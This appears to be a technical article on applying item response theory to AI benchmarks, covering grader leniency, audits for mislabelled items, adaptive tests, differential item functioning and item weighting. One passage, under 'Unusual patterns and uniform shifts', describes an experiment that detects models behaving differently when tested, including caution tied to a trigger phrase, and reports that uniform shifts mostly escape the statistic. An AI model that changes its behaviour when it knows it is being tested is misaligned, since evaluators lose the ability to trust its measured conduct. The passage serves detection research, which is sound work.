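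Finally, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the estimates depend on which models are in the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found that the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. For agents, a row in the table usually represents a model together with the software that runs it. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that the estimated ability therefore partly reflects that software.

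Item estimates also depend on the estimation method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools on results simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. One of the four tools was a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used to diagnose shortcomings in 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Because item estimates can be unreliable, an unusual value for a single item is a reason to inspect that item, but it doesn't measure how lenient the grader is.

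### Audits that find faulty items

Auditors use IRT to decide which items people should inspect first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If that average contains all the information about ability in the results, the Rasch model must hold. Models that pass one item should then be more likely to pass any other, and the correlation between two items should never be negative. Truong and colleagues flag the items that break this rule.

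Experts inspected questions that the method flagged in nine benchmarks and found clear flaws in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the method found the faulty questions faster than simpler methods did. Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after reviewers revised the benchmark.

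The method is unlikely to flag an item for leniency alone. If f and s are constant and grading errors are independent across items, lenient grading multiplies the covariance between two items by each item's s − f. If s = 1 and f = 0.4 for both, the covariance shrinks to 36% of its original size but stays positive. It turns negative only when stronger systems pass less often than weaker ones, which typically happens when the answer key is wrong. The 84% is a share of the flagged questions, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

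*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the four-parameter model on a larger scale, with answers from 114 language models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Some items were multiple-choice questions and others asked which of two or more responses was better. The researchers checked whether each item's results fitted better with an upper asymptote of 0, which would mean that the most able models almost never choose the official answer. They flagged 874 items, and about 95% of the 200 most suspicious were probably mislabelled.

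That precision depends on GPT-5.4, which decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments, because people couldn't review 20,000 items. The method also needs a large and varied set of models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 items were mislabelled, compared with 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. The method also flagged six of GPQA's expert-written questions, which the researchers had treated as correct. On such questions, weak models guess and strong models agree on a tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a bad label.

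A wrong label makes a grader reject good work and also accept bad work, because any system that gives the same wrong answer gets credit. On preference tasks, one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had found to be wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmarks' labels, but the researchers couldn't see the training data and don't treat the agreement as proof.

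Both this audit and the safety study left out items on which all the models gave the same result, since such items can't distinguish between models. That is sensible for estimating ability, but it excludes any item so lenient that every model passes it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects on safety benchmarks, where many models score near the maximum. Well-behaved models and lenient judges would both produce such scores, and only by reading the responses could someone tell which explanation is right.

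### Unusual patterns and uniform shifts

Another kind of audit looks at a model's whole pattern of results. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a statistic based on this idea could detect models that behave differently when they know someone is testing them. They told models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item, only in their weakest category, or only when a certain phrase appeared.

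At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those where a phrase triggered the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs where the model was cautious throughout, because the model typically looked 1.7 logits safer and its pattern closely resembled that of an ordinary model at that level. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of these runs.

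If a grader is lenient on only a few hard items, weak systems should pass items that seem beyond them, and the pattern will look odd. If the grader is equally lenient on every item, most of the effect should look like higher ability or easier items. An evaluator then needs a comparison from outside the record, such as outputs that experts have already graded. Comparing groups of test-takers can provide some of this information, but only under further assumptions.

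### Adaptive tests inherit the grader's errors

Evaluators also use IRT to shorten tests. An adaptive test chooses each item according to how the system has done so far. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* describes the loop: choose the most informative item for the current ability estimate, give it to the system, update the estimate, and stop if it is precise enough. The evaluator must already have estimated the items' parameters from other systems. Under the two-parameter model, an item's information is:

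I(θ) = a²·P·(1 − P)

Information is highest when the system has an even chance of passing, because a result that we could have predicted teaches us little.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted two-parameter item response models to results from 102 language models, then used adaptive tests to follow six other language models during training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the adaptive test gave more valid and less erratic results than a random selection with 50 times as many items. They measured validity by how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten items, the adaptive test's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier ten-item method. But these benchmarks all use multiple-choice questions, so a high score on one could predict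 a high score on another even if guessing inflated both.

About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench and two other safety benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. In both studies, a short test that perfectly reproduced a benchmark's results would also reproduce its grading errors.

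Leniency also makes each item less informative, especially for weak systems. With a = 1 and b = 0, a strictly graded item provides 0.105 units of information about a system with an ability of −2. With f = 0.4, it provides only 0.016, so the evaluator needs six to seven times as many items for the same precision. For a system with an ability of 2, the evaluator needs 1.8 times as many. A Rasch-based test would not reveal this problem, because under the Rasch model a 47% pass rate at −2 is nearly an even chance, which makes the item appear almost ideal.

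The two-parameter model partly protects against lenient items, because they tend to have low estimated discrimination and the adaptive test avoids them. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items were mislabelled, so avoiding them can remove real errors. But if only one domain, such as essays, has a lenient judge, the test may mostly avoid that domain, which has the same drawback as removing it.

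### Whether item estimates survive translation

If an item's parameters describe the item itself, they should stay much the same after translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with 102 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on a version of MMLU in seven. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter IRT models separately in each language, then measured how closely the order of the items matched across languages. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and chance would produce values near 0.

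| Parameter (three-parameter model) | Mathematics | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, b | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Lower asymptote, c | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination, a | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |

The moderate agreement on c suggests that the estimates aren't pure noise, which is somewhat encouraging for using c as a sign of leniency. But a stable c could come from answer options that are easy to guess as well as from a grader that passes bad work. Using c also didn't help to choose better items. When Dhar and colleagues selected half of the MMLU items by difficulty alone, the ranking of held-out models matched the full ranking almost perfectly, with a median correlation of 1.00. The correlation fell to 0.69 when they used difficulty, discrimination and c together.

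Low agreement on discrimination is a bigger problem for audits, since low or negative discrimination is one of the main signs of a faulty item. An item may look faulty in English but fine in Swahili, and auditors would have to check whether the translation, the set of models or the answer key caused the difference.

Difficulty was the most stable parameter, but it still varied a lot between languages. For the 250 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of an item's difficulty rank across languages averaged about 49 places, compared with about 72 if the ranks had been random. The problems and their correct answers were the same in every language, so estimated difficulty can differ widely without any change in the grading standard. An evaluator who finds a lower b in one domain than in another therefore can't take this as evidence of a more lenient grader.

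## What differential item functioning can and cannot detect

Lenient grading sometimes helps one group of models more than another. If a grader overlooks mistakes in fluent prose, models that write fluently will pass items that equally able models fail. Psychometricians have well-tested methods for finding such items by comparing groups of test-takers, but these methods can't detect a grader that is equally lenient towards everyone.

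An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. For at least some values of θ:

P(pass | θ, group 1) ≠ P(pass | θ, group 2)

In item response theory, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it has a different curve for each group. *Differential Item Functioning Slides* (2025), from NCME, a US association of testing specialists, quotes the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who wrote in 1980 that such an item is clearly biased. Most psychometricians are now more cautious. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for item bias. For instance, a chemistry question might be harder for chatbots than for equally able students because it includes a diagram, but that would not make it biased, since reading diagrams is part of chemistry.

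A difference in pass rates alone isn't DIF, because a fair item also produces one when groups differ in ability. Psychometricians call that difference "impact." On a Rasch item with difficulty 0, models with ability 1 pass 73% of the time and models with ability 0 pass 50%. If one developer's models all have ability 1 and another's all have ability 0, a fair item should produce this 23-point gap.

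DIF is uniform when one group consistently outperforms equally able members of the other, and non-uniform when the difference isn't consistent (Chen Kaptur, 2024). For example, chatbots might have an advantage over weak students on a question but none over strong ones.

### Two tests for a single item

The Mantel–Haenszel test compares the groups within bands of similar ability:

1. Add up each test-taker's passes on all the other items, as a stand-in for ability.
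2. Sort the test-takers into bands by that total.
3. Within each band, compare the two groups' odds of passing the item.
4. Combine the bands into one odds ratio, giving more weight to bands with more test-takers.
5. Check whether the ratio is large and statistically significant.

Suppose 60 of 100 humans and 80 of 100 chatbots in one band pass. The humans' odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the chatbots' odds are 80/20, or 4, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or 2.67. ETS, an American testing company, converts this to its delta scale by multiplying the natural logarithm by 2.35, which gives 2.3. On that scale, a value below 1 is negligible, and a value of 1.5 or more is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. Here, 2.3 is only just significantly greater than 1. If 6 of 10 humans and 8 of 10 chatbots had passed, the delta would still be 2.3, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

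The bands matter because the groups may differ in ability. Suppose that in a lower band, 5 of 25 humans and 160 of 400 chatbots pass. The odds ratio is also 2.67. Across both bands, 52% of humans and 48% of chatbots pass, so the item appears to favour humans even though it favours chatbots in each band.

Logistic regression uses one equation instead of bands:

log odds of a pass = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

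G is 0 for a human and 1 for a chatbot, and θ is usually the score on the other items.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β0 | The log odds that a human with θ = 0 passes |
| β1θ | The effect of ability, where β1 is the rise in a human's log odds per unit of ability |
| β2G | The chatbots' advantage at θ = 0 |
| β3θG | The change in that advantage as ability rises |

The evaluator fits the equation with only the first two terms, then adds β2G, then β3θG. If adding β2G significantly improves the fit, the item shows uniform DIF, and if adding β3θG improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. With β2 = 0.98 and β3 = 0, a chatbot's odds of passing are 2.67 times a human's at every ability. If β3 is instead −0.49, the chatbots' advantage is 1.96 logits at an ability of −2 and disappears at an ability of 2, above which humans have the advantage. The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss a difference that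 reverses like this because it combines all the bands into one ratio.

### Leniency that favours one group

Both tests compare groups of test-takers on a single item, not one domain of items with another, so they can't directly show whether essay grading is more lenient than code grading.

If a judge passes 40% of bad essays from every model, the chance of a pass is f + (s − f)P*(θ), the curve for lenient grading that we derived from item response theory. Since f and s are the same for every model, two equally able models have the same chance of passing whatever group they belong to, so the essays show no DIF and look easy.

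Suppose the judge passes every good essay, but also passes 60% of bad essays from fluent models and 20% of bad essays from plain-spoken ones. At an ability where half of each group's essays are good, the fluent models pass 80% of the time and the others 60%, so the odds ratio is 2.67, as in the worked example. At an ability of −2, on items with a = 1 and b = 0, the pass rates are 65% and 30%, and the odds ratio rises to 4.4. At an ability of 2, the pass rates are 95% and 90%, and the odds ratio falls to 2.1. The leniency therefore appears as non-uniform DIF that is greatest among weak models, because they produce the most bad essays for the judge to pass wrongly.

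A perfect judge could also pass 80% of one group's essays and 60% of the other's if the first group was better at that kind of essay. We can't tell from the record of passes and failures whether the judge was lenient or the first group was better. A DIF flag is a good reason to have experts regrade both groups' essays, because only a lenient judge will have passed a lot of bad ones.

### The anchor problem

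A DIF test has to match the groups on ability, and it normally estimates ability from the rest of the evaluation. The items it uses for this are called anchors. The test assumes that all, or at least most, of the anchors are fair to both groups. If most are lenient towards one group, the test can flag the fair items instead of the lenient ones.

Suppose fluent and plain-spoken models are equally able, and an evaluation has 20 items. On each of 16 items, a lenient judge gives fluent models a one-logit advantage, while the other four have strict graders. Estimating ability from all 20 items overstates the fluent models' ability by about 0.8 logits. Compared with plain-spoken models with the same estimated ability, fluent models do much worse on the strict items and only slightly better on the lenient ones.

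| Items used as anchors | Fluent models' apparent advantage on lenient items | On strict items |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | +0.2 logits | −0.8 logits |
| The 16 lenient items | 0 | −1.0 logit |
| The 4 strict items | +1.0 logit | 0 |

On the ETS scale, an advantage of 0.2 logits converts to 0.5, which is negligible, while a disadvantage of 0.8 logits converts to 1.9, which is large. An auditor would conclude that the four strict items are biased against fluent models. The usual remedy, purification, is to remove the flagged items from the anchors and run the test again. Here that makes the problem worse, because only the lenient items remain as anchors, and they now appear unbiased.

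All the rows of the table describe the same results, so the evaluator needs outside evidence to choose between them, such as a set of items that experts have graded to the target standard. The anchors also have to measure the same ability as the suspect items. Machine-checked proofs are graded very strictly, but they would be poor anchors for essays because some models are better at proofs.

### Humans and chatbots on the same questions

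*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to two multiple-choice exams: a 22-question high-school chemistry exam taken by 931 students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. The researchers also gave the exams to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot took each exam 20 times, for a total of 120 "artificial students".

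The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each exam. With logistic regression, the researchers flagged a question only if the result was significant and the fit improved by a minimum amount.

Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons why the questions flagged by logistic regression might favour chatbots or students.

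| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the experts pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Avoiding a common misconception about the particles in table salt |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Keeping track of concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting incomplete diagrams of particles |
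| 7 | 97% | 67% | Interpreting incomplete diagrams of particles |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Subtle wording and a long calculation |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Subtle wording and an error carried over from question 14 |

The explanation about diagrams is plausible, but the one about long calculations is less convincing, because question 16 also has several steps and chatbots did very well on it. The experts knew which group each question favoured, and they didn't check whether any unflagged questions had the same features. Explaining DIF is hard even with much more data. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. They suggest this may be why expert reviews of flagged items are often inconclusive.

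To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and reran both tests 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs, and scores on all three barely correlated with scores on the rest of the exam. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, but only for questions whose correlation with the rest of the exam is at least 0.2.

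They consider the Mantel–Haenszel test too noisy to use alone, partly because the two tests seemed to disagree. But the tests gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged, which suggests that one test's direction labels are reversed. The logistic regression labels match the pass rates in the table. The Mantel–Haenszel test also produced only about one false alarm per run on the entrance exam, so such false alarms can't explain most of its 29 flags.

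A bigger problem for both tests is that the 120 artificial students were six chatbots answering 20 times each. If a chatbot gives the same answer nearly every time, its 20 attempts provide little more evidence than one. Replacing the chatbots with 60 different students couldn't reveal this problem, because those students answered independently. The flags are therefore good evidence about these six chatbots on these questions, but much weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

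We can't learn much about leniency from these results, because everyone's answers were marked against the same key. The study shows that two groups with similar overall scores can have very different strengths. The newer chatbots might have seen some of the questions in training, which would look like DIF in their favour.

### Developers and model families

Comparing humans with models is an obvious way to check whether an exam measures the same thing in both. For comparisons among models, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests grouping by family, architecture or training method. The best choice depends on the suspected fault. If a judge might prefer the style that a certain training method produces, models trained that way should form one group. Grouping by developer would be less useful if each developer used several methods.

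In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where passing usually means refusing a harmful request. Two language models judged each response, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark. The researchers sorted the models into three ability bands for the Mantel–Haenszel test. Because testing 398 items would produce some flags by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without differential item functioning and set the threshold so that 95% of the simulations produced no flags.

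When the researchers matched models on overall ability, 13 items showed DIF between the two developers. When they matched them separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one did. Most of the original flags may therefore have come from treating three behaviours as one. A model's tendency to reproduce song lyrics, for example, may depend more on what it memorised than on how readily it refuses. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between developers, since the ability estimates came from the same items being tested for DIF, which is the anchor problem again.

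The same study gives an example of impact without DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no item showed DIF between the two groups. As far as the test could detect, the gap on each item was no larger than expected from the groups' overall abilities.

With so few models, the test might miss a lot. Eleven Anthropic models in three bands average fewer than four per band, so one model's result can change a band's pass rate by 25 percentage points or more. The models also aren't independent, because those from one developer share training data and methods. Chen Kaptur notes that standard DIF tests aren't well suited to respondents who come in clusters, such as patients from the same region, and related models are an extreme case.

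Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied far more models. They used results on five benchmarks from thousands of models in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Many were variants that different people or organisations had made and uploaded. They split the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models together to reduce the effect of related models. They used one half to find the items with the least DIF between families, ranked the other half on those items alone, then swapped the halves.

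Selecting items by differential item functioning (DIF) barely changed the overall rankings, but on four of the five benchmarks it reversed 31–47% of close pairs, meaning models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other. Randomly selecting the same number of items, with the same mix of topics and difficulty, typically reversed only 11–25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, selecting by DIF reversed no more pairs than random selection did.

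No family gained on every benchmark, which is evidence against a general bias towards any one family. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF items are fairer, since those items may leave out skills that some families are really better at. Models from different owners are also not fully independent, because they can share a base model. The result is still a good reason to ignore a one-point lead between models from different families unless the lead remains when the items are changed.

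### Differences that no group label captures

An evaluator has to choose the groups before running a DIF test, and may choose the wrong ones. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that needs no groups. A latent space item response model places every AI model and every item on a map and estimates:

log odds of a pass = θ + item easiness − distance on the map

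Researchers fitted a two-dimensional map to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Both models and items have positions on the map, and if two items are equally easy, a model is more likely to pass the closer one. The researchers then looked at what neighbouring items had in common.

Web of Lies is one of several tasks in which a model's habitual answer was sometimes correct. It has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One model got all the "Yes" questions right and all the "No" questions wrong, while another did the reverse. Each probably gave the same answer every time, although the data include only whether answers were correct. A model that always answers "Yes" gets nearly half of the questions right whatever its ability, so the answer key is completely lenient toward it on those questions.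 A differential item functioning (DIF) test between model families would miss this unless the habit was more common in one family than another.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from which particular items it answered correctly. Two models, one based on Phi and the other on DeepSeek, differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Removing the estimated effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

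The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the researchers scored answers both by the letter of the chosen option and by its text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.88 after a similar adjustment to the letter-based ranking. If items with the same answer also have similar content, the adjustment can remove real ability along with a habit of choosing certain answers.

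A latent space model can't detect uniform leniency either. If a grader raises every model's log odds of passing an item by the same amount, the estimate of the item's easiness rises and the map stays the same.

### The same models in several languages

Some researchers use DIF to check translated benchmarks, but Dhar and colleagues argue that classical DIF is ill-defined across languages. It requires two groups matched on ability, whereas with a translated benchmark the same models answer in both languages, and the language affects their overall performance. Suppose a model solves far more mathematics problems in English than in Swahili. If ability means skill at mathematics, the model is equally able in both languages and most of the Swahili items show DIF, but if it means skill at mathematics in a given language, the model is less able in Swahili and there may be no DIF.

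They nevertheless ran a DIF test that doesn't assume equal ability in every language. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, then tested whether each remaining item was unusually hard or easy compared with its English version. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items showed DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%.

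These results show which translated items changed relative to the anchors. If translation into Swahili made every item one logit harder, the test would flag none of them, and the added difficulty would appear as lower estimated ability.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares each model's responses to the same item in Chinese and English. It doesn't treat the differences as conventional differential item functioning, because it doesn't adjust for an underlying trait.

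### Comparing graders instead of groups

An evaluator can check whether a domain's grading is lenient by having two graders score the same outputs, as METR did with tests and maintainers. The evaluator then doesn't need to match test-takers on ability or choose anchor items.

Suppose a benchmark's usual graders and a panel of experts each judge 200 essays and 200 code patches, and the experts apply the target standard.

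| Verdicts | Essays | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 117 |
| Only the usual grader passes | 65 | 8 |
| Only the experts pass | 5 | 3 |
| Both fail | 45 | 72 |

The experts failed 110 essays and the usual grader passed 65 of those, so f is 0.59. For patches, f is 8 out of 80, or 0.10. McNemar's test uses only the outputs on which the graders disagree to test whether one is more lenient overall. If they were equally lenient, the disagreements should split about evenly. The essay split of 65 to 5 is far too uneven to be chance, but the patch split of 8 to 3 could easily be. The usual essay grader is therefore clearly more lenient than the experts, but we have no such evidence for the patch grader.

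The evaluator can also calculate f separately for each group of models. If f is 0.59 for both fluent and plain-spoken models, the judge is lenient, but a DIF test would probably not detect it. If f is 0.80 for the fluent models and 0.35 for the plain-spoken ones, some of the fluent models' lead comes from the grading. Each group needs its own sample of bad outputs, so this takes more of the experts' time.

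causalfragility-lab's *aiDIF*, a software package for tests with AI scoring, combines the two kinds of comparison. It measures each item's DIF under human scoring and under AI scoring, then takes the difference. If an essay question is half a logit harder for one group whoever scores it, the difference is zero, because the AI has only reproduced the human pattern. If it is half a logit harder under human scoring and 1.2 logits harder under AI scoring, the AI has added 0.7.

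However, the package works with estimated item parameters rather than the verdicts themselves. Each set of estimates can have its own arbitrary zero, so the package has to put them on the same scale. One of its two settings does this by assuming that most items are unbiased. If the AI favours one group equally on every item, this setting treats the whole advantage as a difference between scales and reports no bias. An evaluator who has both graders' verdicts on each output can avoid the problem by comparing them directly.

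## How to weight difficulty and ease of checking

Even after learning how lenient each grader is, an evaluator has to decide how much each item should count. Counting every item equally is also a choice of weights, and usually an accidental one, because each domain's influence depends on how many items the builders could produce for it. The weights should instead depend on the purpose of the score and on whether AI systems have a single general competence for it to measure.

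### Is there one general competence?

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats competence as a single quantity. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks with a formula that resembles the two-parameter item response model, but with whole benchmarks in place of items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because models tested on several of them link the results together. The links are imperfect. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, some results come from outside sources that generally didn't test every model with the same software.

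A single scale makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so subject matters surprisingly little. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that some of these correlations are high because the data are sparse and span several years. Newer models outscore much older ones on almost any task, which raises the correlations even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths.

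Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two explanations for the correlations. Models may have an underlying general ability, or developers may work separately on every domain and release all the improvements together. If the second explanation is right, a domain that developers neglect could fall far behind without affecting the index. Epoch AI is unsure how far training carries over to tasks that are hard to verify, though it thinks little may be lost in the transfer.

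Even a perfect correlation between scores in two domains would justify only a single ranking of the models. Suppose three models succeed at 50%, 70% and 90% of coding tasks and at 10%, 20% and 40% of strategy memos. The models rank in the same order in both domains, but each model's coding score greatly overestimates its success at memos.

Other analyses find more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension and a smaller second one, which it named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Its estimates vary by dimension, which a single number would hide. They put AI ahead of every group of humans on scientific knowledge by the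 summer of 2026, about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and still behind human experts on fluid intelligence.

The number of abilities that researchers find also depends on their methods. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark covering many subjects. They attributed 99.8% of the variance that the questions share to one general factor. However, they calculated this figure from a model that assumes a single ability, and their formula gives nearly 1 for any long test. If the factor explained only 9% of the variance in each question, the formula would still give 0.98. Their other checks are more informative. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of results, and ability in each of the four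 largest subjects correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. But all the questions were multiple-choice, so the study can't show whether the same ability extends to work that is hard to check.

### A profile of demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) replaces a single score with a profile. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and understanding other people's beliefs. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

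A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it passes half of the items, counting only items that demand no more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 on natural sciences and passed 62% of the items used for that estimate. If someone repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its pass rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. A profile of abilities therefore depends much less than an average pass rate on how many items of each difficulty the benchmark includes.

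The researchers also used the demands to predict which items a model would pass. They measured how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen pass a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 15 models, the score was 0.84 for familiar kinds of task, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This may be the same measure under another name, since the preprint gives 0.88 for GPT-4o.

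The method handles one source of leniency by recording how easy each item is to guess, but its 18 demands don't describe the grader. If a grader passes all good work and 40% of bad work, a model passes half the time when only one in six of its answers is good, so the method overestimates its ability.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which uses the scales to follow models over time, notes that the profile is also limited because the items are text-only and none has a demand rated above level 5. It gives an example of how a model with very uneven abilities can get the wrong profile. Suppose a question needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1 respectively. The model fails because its natural science ability is too low, but the method counts the failure against its formal science ability.

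### Capability has no natural unit

Any rule that gives extra credit for difficulty needs a measure of how much more capability a hard item represents. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the equal steps come from the curve chosen to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with α = 1, the logistic curve treats rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% as equal gains in capability. A curve with a different shape could fit the scores about as well and make the second gain larger. Unless we assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, we can rank the models but can't say how far apart they are.

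Measuring difficulty in hours doesn't give us a unit of capability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, each doubling of the horizon would be as large an advance as all earlier progress combined. That seems implausible when a single new version of a model can double the horizon.

Despite this objection, we can still use capability scores to rank models and predict their results. But it means we can't discover from capability itself how many easy items one hard item is worth, so an evaluator has to justify the weights by their purpose.

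### Weights for estimating ability

If the purpose is to estimate a single ability, item response theory gives the best weights. Under the Rasch model, the most probable ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number:

P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ) = number of passes

The ability estimate depends only on how many items a model passes, so passing a hard item counts no more than passing an easy one. In the earlier three-item example, a model that passes the two hardest items gets the same estimate, about 0.8, as one that passes the two easiest. At that ability, passing the two hardest has a probability of 0.04, compared with 0.33 for passing the two easiest. But failing the easiest item is as strong a sign of low ability as passing the hardest is of high ability, so the two cancel out.

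Difficulty matters when systems take different items, because passing eight out of ten hard items implies a higher ability than passing eight out of ten easy ones. This is the main sense in which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses what Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls "difficulty-based task weighting". Hard items also make estimates for strong systems more precise. For a system with an ability of 3, an item with a difficulty of 3 provides about five and a half times as much information as one with a difficulty of 0.

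The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination, a. A pass on an item with a = 2 counts as much as four passes on items with a = 0.5. The hardest items don't necessarily have the highest weight. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that engineering questions had the highest median difficulty, 1.65, but the lowest median discrimination, 0.77. Computer science questions had a median difficulty of about 0.10 and a median discrimination of 2.63. At those medians, a pass in computer science counts 3.4 times as much as a pass in engineering. The exact ratio is uncertain because the analysis used only 18 engineering questions and 29 models.

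If the grader also passes some bad work, the item has a lower asymptote, c, and the weight becomes:

weight = a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

For a grader that passes all good work, this equals *a* times the share of passes at that ability level that go to good work. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.4.

| Ability | Chance of acceptable work | Chance of a pass | Weight of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
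| −2 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Three-quarters of the passes by a system with an ability of −2 are false, so each pass counts only about a quarter as much as it would with a strict grader. At an ability of 2, nearly all the passes are real and need almost no discount. Evaluators should therefore discount lenient items most for weak systems.

These weights depend on the ability the evaluator is trying to estimate, so a program has to alternate between updating the weights and updating the estimate. The evaluator also needs a value for c, which should come from experts regrading the outputs of systems similar to the one under test.

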